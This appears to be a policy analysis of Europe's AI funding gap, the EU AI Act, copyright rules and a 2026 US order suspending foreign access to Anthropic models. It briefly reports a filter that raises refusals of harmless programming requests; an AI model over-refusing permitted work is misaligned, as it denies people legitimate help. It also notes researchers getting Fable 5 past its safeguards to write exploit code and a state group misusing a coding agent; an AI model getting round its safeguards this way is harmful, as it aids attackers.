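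The cloud companies also build for themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts capital spending in 2026 at $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, notes that together they are spending nearly three times as much as two years ago. Some of this money pays for warehouses and for data centres in Europe, but at this rate the four companies spend €200 billion, the EU's headline target for AI investment, in less than four months.

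The large American technology companies may be spending too much on AI. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more cash in the third quarter than their operations brought in, and on 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion of market value. If the boom ends in a crash, European governments will be glad they didn't match this spending, and they could buy chips cheaply. But Mistral and Cohere would also struggle to raise money, and they have no advertising or retail business to fund them.

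### Why large late rounds are scarce

A start-up usually raises a small "seed" round, then a larger Series A, and then still larger rounds as it grows. According to the OECD, the average AI deal in 2025 was $11.8 million at an early stage and $131 million at a later stage. Europe has enough investors for many early-stage deals. The EU had 324 unicorns (start-ups that have reached a $1 billion valuation) in 2025, up from 223 in 2021, though the European Commission considers that too few for an economy of its size.

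Early-stage funding may be a bottleneck as well as late rounds. Tech.eu's *Antler research reveals Europe’s unicorn boom is masking an early-stage funding crisis* (2026) reports that fewer than one in ten European seed-stage companies reach Series A. Antler, which produced the research, invests in very young companies and so has an interest in drawing attention to them, but companies that fail at that stage never get as far as raising late rounds.

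Pension funds are a large source of American venture capital. Draghi's 2024 report put pension assets at 142 per cent of GDP in the United States, 100 per cent in Britain and 32 per cent in the EU. Most EU countries pay pensions from current contributions, so they have no large fund to invest. Where funds exist, rules and habit favour bonds and shares that are easy to sell. British workplace schemes also compete on low fees, which makes venture funds, with their high fees, less attractive.

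Big pension funds do not guarantee capital for domestic companies. Canada's eight largest manage more than C$2 trillion but invest most of it abroad. Britain has a similar problem. The OECD estimates that British venture investors put $20.7 billion into AI companies worldwide in 2025, one and a half times what British AI companies received from all investors. Some of that money was not British, because many London funds manage money for foreigners, but the estimate suggests that London investors have capital and see better uses for it elsewhere.

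Investors also need a way to get their money out, normally by selling the company or listing it on a stock exchange. Europe has more than 30 exchanges, but few have many investors who understand AI. A founder who expects to list in New York or sell to an American company has good reason to move to the United States early. Draghi found that 40 of the 147 unicorns founded in the EU between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

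Differences in national company law also add to the cost of investing across borders. An investor in Paris who backs firms in Tallinn, Madrid and Munich has to deal with separate rules on share classes, insolvency and employees' share options. The legal fees can put an investor off a €2 million round, though they hardly matter in a billion-euro one.

Young companies could do without some of this capital if they had large customers, but public bodies often ask for years of accounts and a record of similar contracts, which a new company cannot have. Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion of public AI contracts in Europe from 2013 to 2024, of which Britain awarded $1.6 billion. The American figure is $20.4 billion, but it includes research grants, so the difference in purchasing is smaller.

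### Proposed remedies

Draghi recommended a single supervisor for EU capital markets, larger private pensions, joint borrowing and a common legal form for innovative companies. He estimated that the EU needed an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year for all purposes, including energy and defence. A year later, the European Policy Innovation Council, a Brussels think tank, judged that the EU had fully carried out about 11 per cent of his recommendations. Joint borrowing has made the least progress because several northern governments oppose it.

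The plan for a common legal form has got further. In March 2026 the Commission proposed "EU Inc.", a type of company that founders could register online within 48 hours for less than €100, under the same rules in all 27 countries. It asked governments and the European Parliament to agree on the proposal by the end of 2026. The new form would make small cross-border investments simpler, but national law would still govern most tax and employment questions, and companies would still have to find buyers for a €3 billion share issue.

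The main proposal for public funding is the European Competitiveness Fund, part of the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. The Commission wants about €51.5 billion of the fund to go to digital technology. In November 2026, a group that included Yann LeCun, Philippe Aghion and the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs and Lovable called for a dedicated AI allocation in that budget, according to Euronews' *Europe cannot 'sleep through the AI revolution'* (2026). A dedicated allocation would protect the money from other claims and make it possible to track how it was spent. It would also commit the EU until 2034 in a field where plans are outdated after a year, so it would need regular reviews.

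According to Xinhua, von der Leyen told EU leaders in Dublin that month that technological sovereignty would take a much larger sum, at least €500 billion. The four American cloud companies will spend that much in about ten months. Her figure covers far more than AI models, and nobody has said who would pay it.

Britain has concentrated on pensions. In May 2025, 17 pension providers signed the Mansion House Accord, a voluntary promise to put 10 per cent of their main workplace funds into private assets by 2030, half of it in Britain. The government expected about £25 billion to go into British assets, but these include roads, housing and wind farms. If a tenth went to AI companies, they would get £2.5 billion over several years. That would help a company like Fractile but make little difference to one the size of OpenAI.

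Canada needs to attract its pension funds to Canadian companies more than it needs to make the funds larger. In December 2024 the government proposed lifting a rule that stops pension funds from holding more than 30 per cent of a Canadian company's voting shares, and promised C$1 billion for a new programme to make venture investments alongside private investors. The funds still choose where to invest, and their duty is to pensioners. The government's stake in Cohere avoids that problem because it uses public money.

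### New money and relabelled money

It is hard to say how much the EU spends on AI. Warso and Keseru (2026), in *From Frameworks to Factories*, a study for Open Future, tried to trace this spending and found that the EU has no consistent way to label it, so a hospital's AI project may appear in the accounts as health, research or regional development. Several flagship programmes also have no budget of their own. GenAI4EU, for example, draws on three existing programmes, and the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform redirects money from others.

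Von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a €200 billion investment target, in February 2025. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and the other €50 billion was to come from the EU. The private investors have published little about how or when they will invest. The EU's share includes €20 billion for gigafactories, of which only a small part is secure. Warso and Keseru call the target a tenfold increase on the EU's 2018 ambition of €20 billion, but that ambition was €20 billion a year for a decade, which also totals €200 billion. If the InvestAI money were spent over five years, the annual rate would be double the 2018 figure.

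The European Tech Champions Initiative gives money to venture funds that invest in late rounds. Its first version attracted €3.85 billion from six governments and the European Investment Bank Group. For the second, the group has committed €1.25 billion, hopes to reach €15 billion with private investors, and projects up to €80 billion once the funds and their partners have invested. The €1.25 billion committed so far is less than 2 per cent of that projection.

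Moving existing money from a weak programme to a good one can do as much as adding new money. But because some of the money is relabelled, adding together InvestAI, the Competitiveness Fund (which would absorb 14 existing programmes) and the bank's schemes would count some euros two or three times.

### What the AI Act asks of model developers

Critics of EU regulation argue that lighter rules would be enough to attract investment. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and ASML, asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. They were right that important technical standards were not ready, and companies can't design for a rule whose details don't exist.

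The Act requires any developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU to document how it built and tested the model, give technical information to companies that build on it, have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Free open-weight models are exempt from the first two requirements. A model above the "systemic risk" threshold of 10²⁵ operations loses that exemption, and its developer must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

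These duties bind OpenAI as well as Mistral, so they give neither an advantage among European customers. But Mistral's Large 4 is very probably above the EU's threshold and below California's, so the company faces heavier duties at home than it would in California. Mistral can afford the work. Employing 50 people on it at €150,000 each would cost €7.5 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the revenue Mistral expects. Mistral, Cohere and Domyn have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how to comply.

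The duties on model developers began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The changes agreed in May 2026 kept those dates but delayed the rules for high-risk uses. Those rules will now apply to software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI inside regulated products from August 2028. The delay mainly helps companies that apply AI and their customers. It affects Mistral indirectly, because a bank unsure of its own duties may put off buying a model.

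Deregulation also has political limits. In surveys cited by the European Commission, about four in five Europeans said they want AI carefully regulated for safety, even if that slows developers down.

Employment law may discourage risky projects more than the AI Act does. The economists Yann Coatanlem and Olivier Coste estimate that dismissing staff in a restructuring costs a large company about 31 months of salary per person in Germany and 38 in France, compared with seven in the United States. A company that expects most of its experiments to fail will prefer to run them where dismissing staff costs less. These costs affect SAP or Siemens more than a start-up, which can close if its project fails, and they might help explain why Europe's big companies have not built their own AI laboratories.

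### Training data

EU law lets companies copy publicly available works to train models unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form. Scientific institutions may copy them even if the owner has opted out. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics, and that the exception for training did not cover memorisation. If higher courts agree, a developer could obey every opt-out and still be liable for works its model has memorised.

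American law is more permissive but still carries risk. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, which is more than Mistral hopes to earn in a year. Legal uncertainty therefore favours companies that can afford such settlements.

Personal data raises a separate problem, because text from the internet contains many names. EU data protection law allows a developer to use personal data for a "legitimate interest" if it needs the data and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. National regulators apply this test case by case. Meta postponed training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year while the Irish regulator examined its plans. The Commission has proposed stating in the law that AI training can be a legitimate interest, which would shorten such disputes but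 not end them.

These laws probably deprive European developers of some data and create a lot of legal work for them. They don't protect those developers from American competitors that trained their models elsewhere under looser rules. Under the AI Act, every developer that sells in the EU should respect European opt-outs wherever it trains, but an author has little chance of proving that a developer ignored one when training a model in Texas.

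### Britain and Canada as a comparison

Neither Britain nor Canada has an equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Canada's bill died when Parliament was suspended in January 2025, and Britain has relied on its existing regulators. If the Act were what holds Europe back, both countries should look much more like the United States than they do.

Britain and Canada attract at least twice as much AI investment as the EU for their size, according to Stanford HAI's figures. If the EU's AI Act caused the whole difference between Britain and the EU, the EU would have received another $16 billion in 2025 without it, about a seventh of OpenAI's February round. On the OECD's higher figure for Britain, the gain would be $57 billion, roughly half of that round. The true effect must be smaller, since Britain also has London's financial industry, larger pension funds and DeepMind's former staff.

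Neither Britain nor Canada shows what a lightly regulated Europe would look like. Britain kept the EU's data protection rules almost unchanged, and its copyright law is stricter than the EU's, allowing data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. Ministers proposed a wider exception in 2024 but retreated after musicians and writers protested. In Canada, nobody yet knows whether copyright exceptions cover AI training, and news publishers are suing OpenAI there.

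The timing of investment is better evidence of regulation's effect. The funding gap was already large before the EU's duties on AI models applied. From 2013 to 2024, American AI companies raised about $471 billion, according to Stanford HAI, while German and French companies together raised about $24 billion. European start-ups had their best quarter for funding in four years when the Commission gained its power to fine model developers, so that power evidently did not deter investors much.

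### The Technological Sovereignty Package

In June 2026 the Commission proposed measures to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The most important, besides the new chips law, is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would give European suppliers an advantage in some public contracts and speed up permits for data centres.

Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. If a thousandth of that went to European AI developers, they would earn €2 billion, about twice Mistral's revenue target. A government order would also be more useful than a grant, because a company can borrow against it, as Mistral does with the capacity it sells in advance.

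The *Europe 2031* scenario raises the obvious objection that favouring domestic suppliers would give agencies worse software at a higher price. European cloud companies also have only about 15 per cent of their home market, so they could not replace Amazon and Microsoft quickly. Defenders can answer that a preference need not be a ban, and that a government could apply it to tax records but let cyber defence teams use the strongest model. The United States has favoured domestic suppliers since the Buy American Act of 1933. The public may accept some extra cost, since the European Commission reports that 58 per cent of Europeans would switch to an EU-based digital provider even if it were slightly more expensive.

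Trade law is a harder obstacle. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, the EU has promised American, British and Canadian suppliers equal treatment in many public contracts, with an exception for essential security. The United States would probably retaliate against a broad preference for European suppliers. A rule based on EU ownership would also exclude every British start-up and Cohere, despite Cohere's acquisition of a German company. If the EU wants Britain and Canada as partners in AI, it will have to treat their companies as trusted suppliers and ask for the same in return.

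Faster permits have fewer opponents, though residents near a planned site may have less chance to object. Faster permits would help American cloud companies at least as much as European ones, because the American companies have the money to build. They would also help little where the wait for a grid connection is much longer than the wait for a permit.

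## Whether foreign access to American models can be relied on

Preferring European suppliers makes more sense if American ones might stop serving Europe. In June 2026, an American government order led Anthropic to take its two best models offline for 18 days. Foreign users then regained access to the public model, but the American government kept the power to cut them off again.

### From April to September 2026

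Anthropic itself imposed the year's first limit on access. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it thought the model's hacking skills made a public release too dangerous. Roughly 200 organisations received it, including the US government, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). Canada, the EU and others asked for access.

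On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test those safeguards in the weeks before the release.

Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, but customers could still use its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

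The two sides disagree about how serious the danger was. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the former White House AI adviser David Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that at least eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If that is right, the order did very little to hinder attackers while depriving defenders of a useful tool.

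G7 leaders met in Évian, France, the following week. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to an Associated Press report carried by WOKV. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members, including Britain and Canada, were "quite annoyed and upset". Diplomats told Reuters that the leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026).

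On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5, and Anthropic described these partners as US organisations. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that there were more than 100. Their foreign employees could also use the model, so a Canadian working for an American power company was covered before the Canadian government was.

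The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the department reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but as a result, harmless programming requests are refused more often.

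Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access by 10 September, three months after the first partners. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the talks lasted five months and that ENISA is also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

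### How export law reached an online service

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect at once and require no public consultation. The department had used them before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter cited two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using such grounds against every foreign person.

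American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent resident. A British engineer in Boston with a green card could have kept using Fable 5, while a British colleague there on a work visa could not. An online service usually has a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, none of which reveals immigration status. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed the colleague on a visa and cut off Americans abroad.

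It is unclear whether the department had the authority to do this. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the department might control: the model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model. Weights fit export law best, but they don't leave Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. Some outputs might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build hacking tools. That would justify blocking those outputs, but would justify banning the whole model only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.

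The legal case for controlling remote access to models is weak. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the US Commerce Department advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

The government could reply that access amounts to handing over the technology, because foreign laboratories can use that access to distill the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version customers run, yet under the rules, showing that version to a foreigner in the United States is not an export.

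Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in June over the loss of access. Anthropic chose to negotiate instead. Because the order has ended, a judge may decide there is nothing left to rule on, which would leave it unclear whether another such order would be legal. That uncertainty helps the government, because a company given 90 minutes to comply can't wait for a court to rule.

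### The rules for foreign users now

No published American rule now requires a licence before someone in the EU, Britain or Canada can use Fable 5. But is-informed letters are confidential, so there may be a requirement that has not been published. Bloomberg obtained and published the June letter four days after it was sent.

The newest rule, in force since 19 November, mainly concerns chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A European data centre that wants American chips must therefore be careful about renting capacity to Chinese companies, but the rule does not restrict European customers' use of American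 models. The rule also formally abolished a category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced.

The White House can also influence releases less formally. An executive order of 2 June invites developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The process is voluntary, but HSF Kramer doubts that developers feel free to refuse after what happened to Anthropic. In late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved organisations, at the government's request. Foreign customers can thus face a delay even when there is no order they could challenge.

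HSF Kramer also notes that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If the company can sort users by nationality, under another order it could keep serving Americans while cutting off everyone else. That would make the order less costly for the company and less unpopular in the United States.

### What a contract or a local data centre protects

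A contract can cover notice, prices, reserved capacity and refunds, but it can't require the supplier to break American law. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that ordinary continuity planning missed this risk because it assumed the supplier could fix whatever went wrong. In June, most customers had no contractual remedy.

A data centre in Europe gives European courts authority over the building but does not by itself keep a model running. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Being served from Frankfurt rather than Virginia therefore gave customers no extra protection.

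A copy installed on the customer's own machines, with no outside connection, would be harder to stop. But the June order covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports, so although a European company could have kept its copy running, under American law it would have needed a licence to pass the copy to another company.

Government orders are only one way to lose access, and each kind of interruption needs a different remedy.

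| Interruption | Example | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Government order | The June ban on foreign users | An agreement between governments, and a stored model that the customer has tested |
| Company decision | Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview | A notice period in the contract, and a second supplier |
| Rationing | After its return, subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 | Reserved capacity, preferably with more than one supplier |
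| Higher price | From 8 July, many subscribers had to buy credits to use Fable 5 | A fixed price, and software that works with several models |
| Supplier's financial failure | None among the frontier laboratories so far | A second supplier, and the right to keep running an installed copy |

A second American supplier would help in every case in the table except the first. It would have helped in June, when OpenAI's models stayed available, but it would be useless if Washington applied the same order to every frontier laboratory. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries that produce frontier models, and an open-weight model as a fallback. In practice, the only other country that produces them is China, which many banks and ministries would rule out. They could instead use a weaker model from Mistral or Cohere.

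How much to spend on a fallback depends on what an interruption would cost. Suppose the best model is worth €10 million a year more to a company than its fallback. Losing the best model for 18 days would cost about €500,000, or an average of €250,000 a year if it happened every two years. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. Those chips would cost more than €3 million at the price EuroHPC expects for a gigafactory. Even spread over five years, that is more than twice the expected loss, so the company would do better to rent capacity or store a smaller model. For a power grid under attack, however, 18 days without good defences could cost far more than 18 days' share of the model's annual value.

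### The argument of "Sovereign by necessity?"

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, make the fullest case for treating access as a matter of national security, starting with cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later found that the best public models completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as models from eighteen months earlier. Each attempt cost about £65.

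If defenders need similar models to keep up with attackers, a government that withdraws access weakens its allies' defences. The attackers may keep their access, because they can use open-weight models or create false accounts. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access is becoming part of national defence and that another state can now revoke it.

They recommend several protections that are cheaper than training a frontier model, which few countries could do. A country could run good open models on computers it controls for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. It could also adapt models to its own language and needs for a few million each, and spend tens of millions a year on testing and skilled staff. They also want governments to negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies, and to keep spending on basic computer security, since most successful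 attacks still exploit unpatched systems and stolen passwords.

Woodward and Rogoyski use Britain as their main example. They say its spending will help it run models at home, test them, train national ones and develop skilled people. They do not expect this spending to bring Britain level with the frontier, and the government does not claim otherwise in its official plans. The British supercomputer Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain also cannot buy continued access to American models on its own, so Woodward and Rogoyski consider the remaining risk mainly a diplomatic problem.

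That conclusion fits the facts, but the events in June also showed that a good relationship does not guarantee access. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, yet British users lost access along with everyone else. An agreement to protect access would have to bind the Commerce Department before the next emergency, and the department would be reluctant to give up a power it values because it can be used quickly.

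Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to American models with access to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though it was allied with the United States. The comparison explains why assurances may not satisfy Europeans. It is a less helpful guide to what they should build, because a satellite stays useful for far longer than a frontier model.

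### Two readings of June

The order can be read as proof that dependence is dangerous. The US government acted without warning, published no criteria and initially made no exception for allies. It also kept the legal power it had used. Woodward and Rogoyski answer the objection that June was an aberration by arguing that governments tend to reuse methods that have worked, though they acknowledge that they are generalising from a single case.

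Access may instead have come back because American companies need foreign customers. Rozenshtein thought at the time that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a specialist in AI law at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues that nobody should take the order for a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He has a point, since a government that wanted to coerce Europe would probably have demanded something from it.

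However, the order didn't have to target Europe to harm European users. The quick return is also weaker evidence for the second reading than it seems, because Anthropic was losing business from both American and foreign customers, and nobody outside the negotiations can tell which loss mattered more. The published terms for lifting the ban were security promises to Washington and included no guarantees for customers abroad.

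Foreigners regained access to Fable 5, which is sold to a mass market, at the same time as Americans. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5, which few organisations use, more than two months after American companies did. Commercial interest may therefore protect ordinary business use quite well but do little for national defence. However, Mythos 5 also has fewer safeguards, so caution could explain the difference instead.

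A second order would be much better evidence, especially if Anthropic could by then tell foreign users from American ones. If the government cut off only foreigners and still restored their access within weeks, foreign revenue would seem to protect that access. If the ban lasted for months while Americans kept using the models, the first reading would be right. An order against a company on good terms with the White House would also be useful evidence, because Anthropic had already been in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

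Without waiting for another crisis, governments could also record how much later each new American model reaches approved users in allied countries than those in the United States. For ENISA's access to Mythos 5, the delay was about three months. A shorter delay for the next few models, together with published criteria and a standing exemption for allies, would be good evidence that access had become more secure. If Legion's lawsuit continues, internal records disclosed in it might show whether officials considered foreign customers at all.
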